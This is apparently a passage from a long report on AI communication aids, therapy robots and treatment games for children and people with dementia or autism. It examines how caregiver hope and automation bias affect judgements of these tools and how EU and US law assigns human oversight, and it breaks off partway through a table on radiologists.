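Adults who can read a suggestion before using it are in a much stronger position than Leo. In an early study, *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) asked twelve AAC users to try a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and made requests for help. The participants thought it could save them time and effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style. *Why So Serious?* (2024) tested AI suggestions for humorous comments. Some users would give up some authorship to deliver a joke in time, while others worried about sounding inauthentic. Jokes depend on timing, so giving up some authorship can be sensible for someone who understands the tradeoff.

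The most detailed account comes from Tobias Weinberg, a Cornell Tech researcher who studied himself. He has used AAC full-time for more than a decade, usually by typing on his phone and showing people the screen. For *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), he saved his side of his face-to-face conversations for seven months, almost 20,000 messages. The researchers removed some messages that he didn't want a model to imitate, then trained the model on the rest to continue his sentences as he would. He used it every day for three months.

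He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%, and most often took a single word. In 114 of the 153, he accepted every word offered. The researchers consider this a sign that the model closely matched what he wanted to say, but that overstates the match, because a new suggestion appeared after nearly every word he typed and the 153 messages contain only the few he thought worth using. While helping a friend fix some code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. On his way through an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130.

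Even so, the model had some influence on what he said. He once accepted a phrase about analysing "the themes in the responses" that was accurate but that he had not intended to include. Over time he noticed that the suggestions led him towards familiar subjects and vocabulary. The earlier recording had also affected him: he knew the app was storing his words, so he avoided swearing and dark jokes, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. A dependent whose family collects messages to personalise an aid may not know the messages are being kept, and so has no chance to hold anything back.

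Weinberg and colleagues stress that their study describes one person's experience, and that their conclusions assume users who can read, have no cognitive impairment and can review what the model offers. That user also helped design the app around his own habits. The study therefore gives a good picture of what control over an AI aid involves, including hundreds of refusals, but a parent can't learn from it whether a child who presses a picture has the same control.

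AI can also change how the words sound. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, surveyed 53 AAC users about their synthetic voices and interviewed six. Weinberg describes being unexpectedly happy when he first heard an AI voice that reflected his Argentine background, after more than ten years with voices that sounded nothing like him. Such a voice is a gain for someone who writes his own sentences. But a voice like a nine-year-old boy's could make "Can we go again?" far more moving to Leo's father, even though it would be no more likely that Leo meant it.

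### The cost of unfair doubt

Weinberg's friends often read his screen as he typed, so they saw suggestions appear and vanish. One told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me," though he accepted none of the model's suggestions in almost 98% of his messages. The model helped him speak slightly faster, but he lost some of the credit for what he said.

People in the field disagree about which danger of AI communication aids matters more. According to AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap*, professionals worry that language models may alter or invent what a person says, while AAC users also worry about other people unduly judging their authorship. Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features could give conversation partners the false impression that the software is in control.

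How much listeners trust that a message is the person's own should depend on what that person has already shown they can say. Weinberg wrote his own messages for years before he had a personalised model, so a friend who hears an eloquent sentence from him has good reason to believe it is his. A listener has no such reason when a child's first full sentence appears in the same week as the AI. Treating them alike would be unfair to Weinberg if everyone doubted him, and to the child if everyone stopped looking for what the child could really say.

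### Who chooses the words on the screen

Someone has to choose the words on a communication aid before a child can use it. In *Helping or Homogenizing?*, Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues (2025) studied this stage with trainee speech therapists. The study used visual scene displays, which are photographs with areas that speak a word when touched. These displays suit children who are just beginning to use symbols, but they take skill to set up.

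The researchers gave the trainees photographs and descriptions of imaginary children. One was a seven-year-old autistic boy who understood about 25 words, loved vehicles and liked playing with his sister Cara. Each trainee made two displays with a commercial app and two with a prototype in which a language model suggested the words. The trainees could edit or delete the suggestions and add their own. Results from 16 trainees were usable.

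| | Ordinary app | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per display | 77 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| Median number of speaking areas | 3 | 5 |
| Areas about the people, activity or social interaction | 96% | 85% |
| Areas with a single word | 79% | 92% |
| Areas meant to build social closeness | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The trainees kept 62% of the AI's suggestions unchanged, and the suggestions made up 77% of the words in the finished displays. They were more confident in the displays they had made with AI, but the quality had not clearly improved. Single words suit these children. The researchers also recommend two to four speaking areas to avoid overwhelming them, and more of the AI displays fell outside that range. The AI displays also resembled each other more, although a display works best when tailored to one child.

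Many of the suggestions were good, so keeping most of them isn't a fault in itself. The trainees deleted a third, mostly ones that had little to do with the scene. The difference in social words is striking but rests on very few cases, about five of 94 areas with the ordinary app and one of 153 with AI. No child used the displays, so the study can't show whether the differences would matter in practice.

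The trainees' confidence is more instructive because they had professional training and no personal stake in an imaginary boy, yet felt surer of work that was no better overall. This looks like automation bias that didn't depend on hope. Zastudil and colleagues expect parents to rely on the suggestions even more, since parents know less about language development, but the study didn't test any parents. Parents also know things about their own child that no trainee could, and might notice at once that a display had no way to ask Cara to play. If they don't notice, the boy can't use the display to ask her, and there will be no wrong message for anyone to see and correct.

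### When the caregiver supplies the right answer

Some developers want AI to interpret the sounds that people with little or no speech already make. Kristina Johnson and Jaya Narain created Commalla for this purpose at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A small microphone records a person's sounds at home, and a caregiver labels them on a phone as they happen. Johnson, whose autistic son speaks very little, used a recording of him to illustrate the team's goal of recognizing such sounds automatically, according to The Transmitter's *Researchers publish new dataset on minimally verbal autistic people* (2022).

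*ReCANVo* (Johnson, Narain and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting public collection of 7,077 vocalisations from eight people aged six to 23, none of whom had more than about ten spoken words. A close family member chose from labels such as "delighted", "frustrated", "request" and "self-talk", and could add a few more for that person, such as "help" or "hungry". The researchers asked families to use only labels that fitted the person's usual sounds, and to label a sound only when confident of its meaning.

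Machine-learning researchers score a model against a set of answers they call the ground truth. Johnson and colleagues describe labels from someone with a long relationship with the speaker as the "closest obtainable ground truth", since most of these speakers can't provide labels in words. This is reasonable, because a stranger would do worse. A mother can also see that her son is reaching for a cup, which the recording alone would not show.

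The researchers checked the labels by listening to the surrounding audio, for instance for a parent saying that it was frustrating not to be able to go outside. This is a good way to catch a slip of the finger or a label attached to the wrong sound, but it can't catch a misinterpretation, because the parent's words and label come from the same belief. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that any interpretation "remains, at best, an interpretation".

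The problem becomes more serious once researchers train a model on the labels. Narain told The Transmitter that the model is trained to find patterns in the sounds that are consistent with the labels, and that researchers then test it on new sounds. If the caregiver labelled those too, the score measures how often the model's labels match the caregiver's.

Suppose a mother labels 100 of her son's sounds as either requests or discomfort. She is right about 80 but mistakes 20 signs of discomfort for requests, perhaps because she is so eager for him to ask for things. If researchers score models by how often they agree with her labels, a model that copies her perfectly will score 100% despite being wrong 20 times, while a model that interprets every sound correctly will score only 80%. The researchers would choose the first model, even though the second would be better for the boy.

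Narain reports in *Interfaces and Models for Improved Understanding* that models using only the audio could predict families' labels better than chance. If the families had assigned meanings purely from wishful thinking, the audio should have been little help in predicting the labels. The labels therefore probably follow real differences between the sounds, though some clips also contain background noise, and a model might get part of its score from that noise, such as the sounds of a kitchen. Families could still be consistently wrong, as when a mother labels the same high squeal "delighted" every time but her son makes it because he is overwhelmed.

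*Zero-Shot Transfer Learning to Enhance Communication for Minimally Verbal Individuals with Autism*, an earlier study of one boy by Narain, Johnson and colleagues, trained its models on general recordings labelled by people other than his caregiver. The caregiver coded the test recordings second by second before the models ran on them. The models reached about 70% accuracy for laughter and for negative emotions, and about 51%, close to chance, for self-talk. However, laughter and distress were uncommon in the test recordings, and a calculation from the published results indicates that a program that never detected either would have scored about as well, or better.

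The caregiver had asked the researchers to prioritize catching the sounds of interest, even if this meant more false alarms. That makes sense for distress, because a missed cry could be worse than an unnecessary check. For requests or delight, the same preference would lead the system to report messages the boy had not sent, and a hopeful family would have little reason to complain.

The people most likely to rely on such a system are those who know the speaker least. Narain and colleagues interviewed and surveyed more than 75 families and individuals, who described miscommunication as a major source of stress. Parents said they understood their children much better than teachers or babysitters did. A system that passes on what a mother knows could spare her son a miserable afternoon with a new babysitter, but it would also pass on her mistakes. The babysitter, who sees only the word "request"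 on a screen, would not know that the word came from his mother. A more accurate display would be "His mother would probably call this a request".

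## Trials of robots, companions and treatment software, and who judged the results

Developers of home robots, smart glasses and treatment games usually promise to change the dependent rather than to speak for them. They might promise to make an autistic child more sociable or a person with dementia calmer. The people who judge the results often know that the dependent is using AI, which can affect their judgement even if the AI has no effect.

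### The placebo effect of AI

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people recruited online 20 word puzzles. They told some that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. They told others that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and the rest that it would not adapt to them at all. In fact, everyone got the same puzzles in random order.

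Results from 255 people were usable. Those who thought the puzzles adapted to their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than people without help, and they still rated it higher afterwards, although solving the puzzles lowered ratings by about the same amount in every group. The webcam group's ratings did not clearly differ from those of people without help. Both groups with an imaginary assistant were more inclined to agree that the puzzles had adapted well, but neither made significantly fewer errors. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their performance higher with it, but their error rates again did not differ significantly.

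Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI. They told about half of 64 participants that it would make them more stressed and worse at telling similar letters apart, and told the others that it would help. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with it supposedly off. Even those who had read the discouraging description expected to do better with the AI. Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They were slightly more accurate when they thought it was on (90.1% against 89.4%), a gain of one or two correct answers, compared with the nearly 13 they had estimated. They were also slightly faster, but the gain in speed was no larger among people who had believed in the AI, which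 would be surprising if belief had caused it.

In an online follow-up, 90 people read the discouraging description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This half expected less from the AI than the others did, but still thought it would make them faster and better overall. A warning on the box of a child's robot may therefore do little to lower a hopeful parent's expectations, particularly if the parent only glances at it.

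The newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), is more reassuring. In this small study, people again expected to perform better at a pointing task with a sham AI, but afterward they did not rate the experience any better than without it. One possible reason is that someone moving a pointer can see immediately whether it has hit the target. A mother watching her son play with a robot gets no such feedback about his social skills, so her expectations may last longer. None of these experiments asked anyone to rate another person, so it is uncertain which result applies better to caregivers.

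### Glasses that the parents could see

Four studies published between 2017 and 2020 differed greatly in how well they guarded against placebo effects.

| Product | Participants | Comparison | Who or what measured the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses that name facial expressions | 71 autistic children | Usual therapy without glasses | Parents' reports; tests of recognising emotions |
| Video game for attention | 348 children with ADHD | A different game | A computer test; parents' and clinicians' ratings |
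| Robot seal | 415 people with dementia | The same seal switched off, or usual care | Video recordings; care staff |
| Home robot | 12 autistic children | The month before the robot arrived | A researcher's test; caregivers' ratings |

The glasses, called Superpower Glass, use AI to recognise the expression on a parent's or therapist's face. The child then sees a matching emoji and hears a voice name the emotion. Forty of the children were assigned to use the glasses at home for six weeks on top of their usual behavioural therapy, while the other 31 had only the therapy. Furfaro (2019) reports in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* that parents of children in the glasses group saw more improvement in social skills on one scale, the Vineland. The advantage was about 4.6 points, or roughly 0.3 of the scale's standard deviation of 15. Another measure of social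 skills and two tests of recognising emotions showed no significant difference.

The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Examining the Efficacy of a Mobile Therapy for Children With Autism*, lists the outcome assessor as blinded and specifies that a trained member of the research team would administer the Vineland. The parents who supplied the information knew which children had the glasses, even if the team member did not.

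Parents' hopes do not fully explain the result, though. The same parents completed the other social-skills questionnaire, and hope should have raised those scores as well. All four measures favoured the glasses, so there may have been a small real benefit. If so, it did not last, because the Vineland advantage had disappeared six weeks after treatment ended.

Rebecca Jones, whose team had found parents reporting improvement over eight weeks without any new treatment, told Furfaro that seeing a child in the glasses might have changed how parents perceived the child's behaviour. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, noted that families used the glasses for only about half the recommended time and that 35 of the 71 children dropped out before the end of the follow-up. He thought this might mean that users did not like them. Families may also drop out because a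 parent is too busy, but a child who keeps taking the glasses off gives researchers evidence that parents' ratings do not include.

The glasses had looked better in a pilot study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*. Twelve of the 14 families noticed more eye contact, and scores improved significantly on the social-skills questionnaire that later showed no clear difference between the groups in the larger trial. The pilot had no comparison group. Families kept the glasses for four to 19 weeks, and how long they kept them was not significantly related to how much the children improved. The researchers suggested that the glasses might work equally well however long a family had them. It is equally plausible that something else caused the improvement, although 14 families are too few to show much about the effect of time.

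### A treatment game and its dummy

*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (Kollins, DeLoss and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of AKL-T01, a game that adjusts its difficulty to the player. Its maker, Akili Interactive Labs, sponsored the trial and later sold the game as EndeavorRx. Children aged eight to twelve played it on a tablet for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The comparison group played a word game designed to be just as engaging. Parents, children and investigators did not know which game was the treatment.

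The main outcome was a computer test of attention, on which scores rose by an average of 0.93 points with AKL-T01 and 0.03 with the word game. Dividing the difference by the spread of the changes, about 3.15 points, gives an effect size of 0.29. The word-game group's average hardly changed, even though children had to do badly on this test to enter the trial and regression to the mean might have raised their later scores.

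By contrast, ratings by parents and clinicians improved significantly overall but did not differ between the groups, according to the review *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents*. A parent whose child had spent a month on the word game was therefore about as likely to report fewer symptoms as one whose child had played the therapeutic game. Without the word game as a comparison, the researchers could have presented the parents' ratings as evidence that the treatment worked.

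Another study of the game had no such comparison. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary, reproduced in Innolitics (2020), describes 206 children who played AKL-T01 for a month, stopped for a month and played for another month. Ratings of the children's impairment improved in the first month, remained better during the break and improved further in the last month. Ratings had also improved with the word game in the controlled trial, so the improvement in this study does not show that AKL-T01 was responsible, although the children may have gained something lasting.

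The FDA authorised the game in June 2020 for improving attention "as measured by computer-based testing", and its description of the approved use adds that children may not improve in typical symptoms such as hyperactivity. That wording fits the evidence well, but a parent is more likely to want a child who can finish homework than one who scores better on a computer test. Catalá-López and Hutton (2020) make a similar criticism in their commentary on the trial, *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD*, arguing that treatment should ultimately help children function at school and with other people.

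An objective test can also overstate the benefit of a treatment that resembles it. AKL-T01 rewards children for tapping the right targets on a screen, and the attention test measures how quickly and consistently they react. The children may have improved only at this kind of task. The test is still useful because a parent's hopes cannot directly raise a child's score, but it measures something narrower than what most parents want to know.

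One answer from parents did match the computer result. *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents* reports that parents of children who played AKL-T01 were significantly more likely to say their child's attention had improved. Since the researchers asked about many outcomes, one favourable answer could be due to chance. But these parents did not know which game their child had, so hope is a poor explanation for the difference. They may have noticed a small improvement in attention that the broader symptom scales missed.

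Akili's researchers later tested the game on older players without a comparison group. Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues (2024), in *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic*, enrolled 162 adolescents and 221 adults, whose scores on the attention test improved. The paper's supplement, *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD*, cites three controlled trials in which people who played a dummy game did not improve on this test. That reasonably supports the test scores, though less strongly than a dummy group would have. It could not justify relying on parents' ratings without a comparison group, because those ratings had improved with the dummy game.

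The studies also recorded harm at different rates. In the controlled trial, five of the 180 children who played AKL-T01 (3%) became more easily frustrated. In the uncontrolled study, 27 of the 206 children did (13%), and three of them stopped because of it. Children in the uncontrolled study played for twice as long and most were taking stimulant drugs, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But the lower rate may not apply to families that continue beyond the first month.

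### A robot seal, switched on and off

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and uses AI to respond to touch and its surroundings. In the largest of the four studies, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes to three groups. Residents in nine homes received a working PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Residents in ten homes received a PARO with its robotic features disabled, and residents in the other nine had their usual care. A research assistant gave the resident the seal and left them alone with it.

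On video, residents looked at the working seal more than at the disabled one (effect size 0.61) and talked more (0.29). The working seal did not improve their mood or reduce their agitation significantly more than the disabled seal did. Compared with usual care, the working seal slightly increased pleasure (0.20) and reduced agitation (0.12). Much of the benefit might therefore come from having something soft to hold, although the disabled seal did not clearly beat usual care on pleasure or agitation. The disabled seal's one significant advantage over usual care was that residents spent less time with a neutral expression. Those two groups had differed by about as much before anyone received a seal, so this is weak evidence that the toy helped.

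The care staff also rated each resident's agitation, and their ratings showed no difference between any of the groups. The staff presumably knew by then which kind of seal their residents had, and calmer residents would have made their work easier. Yet they reported less benefit than the camera footage showed, the opposite of what we would expect if hope had biased their ratings.

Both results may be right, because the researchers compared the 15 minutes with the seal to the 15 minutes before it, while the staff rated the previous two weeks. A resident can be calmer with the seal on her lap and as agitated as ever the next morning. Video is better evidence of how residents behave during a session, but families and staff probably care more about how they are over two weeks.

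The video ratings were not fully blinded either. Moyle and colleagues had each research assistant code videos from only one group, to keep them from learning about the others, but the assistants could still see whether the seal was moving. Using different coders for each group also meant that a difference between coders could be mistaken for a difference between treatments, though the coders agreed almost perfectly when the researchers checked them.

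A smaller study, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, compared one robot session a week with three among 85 people with dementia in six group homes. After a month, caregiver burden had fallen significantly in the group with three sessions. The difference in the severity of residents' symptoms was not significant (p = 0.068), which the researchers attribute to the study's size. They also call the improvement clinically meaningful, but the plausible range runs from a benefit of about four points to almost no effect. Caregivers reported both results in a questionnaire, and they would have known how often the sessions took place.

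A caregiver is clearly the right person to ask about her own burden. A care home could reasonably buy the robot to ease that burden, as long as it does not describe the staff's relief as a treatment for dementia.

### Chatbots and tablets

Studies of generative AI have so far tended to rely more on parents than the older trials did. In *ChatGPT-Delivered Physical Activity Intervention for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (June 2025), Aydemir studied 26 families, half of whom received exercise ideas from ChatGPT. The parents who carried out the activities with their autistic children also judged the programme, and reported that it was a feasible way to make the children more active. The evidence came from questionnaires about exercise and feasibility, although a step counter on the child's wrist could have measured activity without relying on anyone's opinion.

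Neither this study nor the AutiHero story study of the same year used blinded ratings of the children. That is forgivable in early research, where the first question is whether families can use a product, which parents can judge well. It becomes a problem when a company or a hopeful reader takes "parents found it feasible" to mean "the children improved".

*Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in the Management of Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports mixed results from controlled trials of tablet programs for autistic children. In a trial by Novack and colleagues, children who used a program to learn to understand words mastered about 50 more targets than children still waiting for it. The effect was very large (2.33), but the number of targets mastered doesn't show how much better a child follows ordinary conversation. Two other trials found no significant difference on their main outcomes.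 In a trial aimed at diet, children in both groups ate more fruit and vegetables, and the program added no significant benefit.

In a trial by Whitehouse and colleagues, the main outcome was a checklist of autism symptoms, usually completed by parents, which showed no significant benefit after three or six months. But on a developmental test, children who used the tablet did better in visual skills at both points and in fine motor skills at six months. Here too a test was more favourable than the checklist. The children may have improved at things the checklist hardly covers, or the result may be partly luck, since the researchers tested several skills.

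### When caregivers and a researcher agreed

In the home robot study, caregivers' judgments and a test agreed on the direction of change. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial of a small tabletop robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to twelve. The robot told stories and led games for each child and a caregiver for up to half an hour a day over a month. It also made eye contact and looked towards things on a screen to encourage the child to share attention with other people.

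A researcher tested that skill, called joint attention, by adding six prompts to ordinary play without the robot, such as looking at something to see whether the child would look too. Nine children had usable results. Their average score was 16.9 a month before the robot arrived, 15.7 on the day it arrived, 20.9 when it left and 18.2 a month later. Scores did not rise during the first month, which served as a comparison, so it is less likely that the later rise came just from the children growing up or learning the test. But about a quarter of that rise only made up for the earlier dip, and half of it was gone a month after the robot left.

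Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact and more attempts to communicate, both with them and with other people. On the first day, however, all 12 caregivers gave a score of 3 out of 5 for the child's eye contact with them. Twelve children with different difficulties are unlikely to have made the same amount of eye contact, so the caregivers may have taken 3 to mean "about the same as usual". If so, the average of 3.75 on the last day depended on how well they remembered what was usual a month earlier.

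The caregivers also rated how easy it was to engage the child in each session, and those ratings showed no trend over the month. This counts against the idea that they were just being generous to the robot. Scassellati and colleagues consider it unlikely that the caregivers noticed more only because they were paying closer attention, since parents of autistic children watch for social behaviour anyway. But parents in the eight-week study without a new treatment presumably watched for it too, and most of them still reported improvement.

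The researcher's test is better evidence because it did not depend on the caregivers' memories. But the researcher probably knew that each child had just spent a month with a robot, and could have given the prompts a little more warmly or scored an ambiguous glance more generously. Scassellati and colleagues describe the work as an open-label pilot, meaning everyone knew about the treatment, and call for randomised trials with proper comparison groups.

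The agreement makes it more likely that the children really changed, at least for a while, but the robot may not have caused the change. For a month, each child had also spent nearly half an hour at a time with a parent or grandparent, playing games that required talking and taking turns. A comparison group that played the same games on the same screen without a robot would have shown whether the robot made a difference.

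## What parents, teachers and clinicians see of the AI they supervise

In the home robot trial, a researcher came to test each child. Families who buy such a robot get no visits, so somebody in the home, school or clinic has to notice if the robot has no effect or does harm. Lawmakers have begun to write rules that depend on this kind of supervision. Hope can distort such supervision, but it can also fail because overseers are absent, deferential, overworked or too pessimistic.

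### What European law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those built into certain regulated products or used in sensitive areas such as education. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the maker must enable an overseer to do. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These five abilities cover most of the power and knowledge that effective oversight needs, but the list doesn't address an overseer who has them all and badly wants the system to succeed.

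The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on organisations that use a high-risk system ("deployers" in the Act). They must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

Schools can be deployers. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the high-risk uses in education are deciding who gets access to it, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring students during tests. Under the draft guidelines, a system stays high-risk even if a person checks its output, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A school whose AI tutor grades pupils would therefore probably need a trained overseer. A talking tablet or a storytelling robot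 fits none of the three uses, although the child using it may be much less able to complain than the pupil with the tutor.

Parents at home have no such duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the clause that exempts people using AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption is sensible, since few people would want regulators to fine a parent for failing to monitor a tablet. But it also means that nobody has to give parents the training and support that a school must give its staff, even if a child uses the same AI tutor in both places.

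The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to anyone yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for listed uses such as education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

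One related duty already applies, but the same amendment weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a psychological bias. They found little in the Act's history to explain why lawmakers chose automation bias and no other. They note that oversight could also be affected by confirmation bias and by algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine even when it is more accurate than a person. A caregiver's wish for good news would be another such bias.

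The text makes the system's maker responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the maker controls only some of the causes. It can change the screen and the instructions, while a school or hospital has more control over tiredness, heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to help, since staff who know nothing about the bias can hardly be competent overseers. This is plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

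They also worry that makers will think displaying a notice is enough to meet the duty. The sham-AI experiments support this concern, because people still expected the imaginary AI to help them even after reading a discouraging description of it.

A regulator would find the bias hard to prove. Suppose a teacher approves 95 of 100 goals that an AI system drafts for her pupils. Her approval rate would be the same whether 95 of the goals were good and she approved only those, or only 70 were good and she approved at least 25 bad ones. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely establish bias, and that an investigator also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Nobody knows the right answer for a message attributed to a child who cannot confirm it.

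When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar requirement for a sentence that an AI aid attributes to a disabled person.

### Alerts for parents and reasons for clinicians

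California has relied more directly on parents. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots used by children, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. If a chatbot's operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent linked to the child's account or connect the child directly to a crisis line (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A California Legislature analysis written before the bill's final passage describes parental controls for setting preferences and time limits and for switching off access for children under sixteen.

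The law leaves some protections to parents but requires operators to assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default. These defaults protect children whose parents never open the settings. New York has gone further with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the New York law bans twelve categories of unsafe features for minors, including chatbots that pretend to be human.

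These laws define vulnerability by age. A minimally speaking man of twenty-five may depend on his mother as much as he did at fifteen, but he has lost the protections for minors.

American regulators rely on clinicians' professional judgement. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's latest guidance on which software qualifies. One condition, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software for time-critical decisions is still regulated. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA is concerned about automation bias, especially when clinicians have little time.

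Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address tools for patients and consumers. The guidance therefore offers no standard for a parent deciding at home whether to believe an app's advice about a child.

Speech-language pathologists often recommend communication aids. ASHA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clinicians in Audiology and Speech-Language Pathology* tells members they have an ethical responsibility to evaluate any technology they use and that claims about an AI tool's efficacy need evidence. It doesn't explain how a clinician with a full caseload should do this evaluation.

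### Parents who do not know

Parents can't judge a chatbot without knowing that their child uses it. In a survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, reported in the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), about 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. If the teenagers answered truthfully, at least 13 of every 64 users, or about a fifth, had a parent who did not report it. The share would be higher if some of the parents who said yes had a teenager who did not use chatbots.

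*The Dawn of the AI Era* (Common Sense Media, 2024), an earlier survey, found a wider gap. Among teenagers who said they had used generative AI, 37% of their parents thought they had. The two surveys covered somewhat different products, and chatbots became much more familiar in between, so comparing them doesn't give a precise trend. Both found that many parents are unaware of what their children use.

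Many parents also leave controls switched off. In the Family Online Safety Institute's 2025 survey, *Connected and Protected*, about half of parents said they used parental controls on their child's tablet, and slightly fewer said so for smartphones. Parents may overstate their use of controls, and company records can give a much lower figure for a particular app. Snapchat's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

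The Snapchat figure is old, concerns social media and leaves out parents who use phone-wide controls instead. But California's alerts can reach only a linked parent. If families linked chatbot accounts at the same rate, the company would have no parent to notify for 98 of every 100 teenagers in crisis, and their safety would depend on the crisis line.

These surveys measure what parents know and do, but not how accurately they judge a system, and they contain no evidence about hope. Being unaware of a system is different from misjudging it. Better awareness would help a father who has never heard of his daughter's chatbot, but it might do nothing for a mother who reads every conversation and misinterprets them all.

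We also can't learn much from the surveys about the parents of dependents, because most of the teenagers could choose an app, hide it and answer a questionnaire about it. The Korean mother must have known about her son's tablet, since she had entered his interests and used it with him every day. For parents like her, the evidence for distorted judgement comes from the placebo trials and the studies of facilitated communication. Parental absence seems a more likely problem with general chatbots and with devices that a child uses alone.

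### Teachers and special-education plans

American schools must write an individualized education program, or IEP, for each pupil who qualifies for special education. The program sets yearly goals, lists the support the school will provide and explains how staff will measure progress. A poor plan can therefore affect a child for a year, and a child with little speech may have no way to object.

For *Hand in Hand* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed teachers about the 2024–25 school year. Of the special-education teachers, 57% said they had used AI to help with an individualized education program (IEP) or a similar plan for a disabled pupil, up from 39% the year before. About 15% said they had used it to write a whole plan.

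The 57% includes teachers who ask AI to tidy up their notes and then check every line, as well as those who paste in a diagnosis and sign whatever comes back, so those figures do not show that teachers are careless. Even a plan that AI drafted in full might be good if the teacher corrected it properly. The survey measures only teachers' use of AI. To find out whether the plans suit the children, somebody who knows each child would have to compare the plan with what the child can do.

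AI can improve how teachers write educational goals. *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (Rakap and Balikci, 2024) compared goals that special-education teachers wrote with and without ChatGPT, and those written with it scored higher for quality. This helps because vague goals are hard to teach or measure. But a well-written goal can still be the wrong one. For example, "Will greet a classmate in four out of five opportunities" is clear and measurable, but useless for a girl who already greets everyone and can't ask to use the toilet.

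An easy goal could also make the AI look successful. If the girl can already do what the goal requires, she may meet it in the first week, and her excellent progress report will give her parents and teacher reason to be pleased with a plan that taught her nothing. Anyone could make this mistake, but a hopeful parent may be slower to ask whether she could do it before the plan began.

Overwork may explain why teachers accept weak drafts, since they want AI to reduce their paperwork, and Laux and Ruschemeier include workload among the causes of automation bias. Teachers may also defer to the AI. The trainee speech therapists who built picture displays with AI felt more confident in their work, although it was no better overall. But neither the survey nor the ChatGPT experiment measured how often teachers approve a bad plan, or whether tired teachers do so more often. There is even less evidence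 that teachers' hopes distort their judgement of AI. The closest evidence is from the ADHD medication studies, in which teachers rated children more favourably when they believed the children had taken a drug.

### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Researchers know much more about how clinicians respond to AI errors, because they can plant them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the scans were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of scans that the radiologists classified correctly.

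| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
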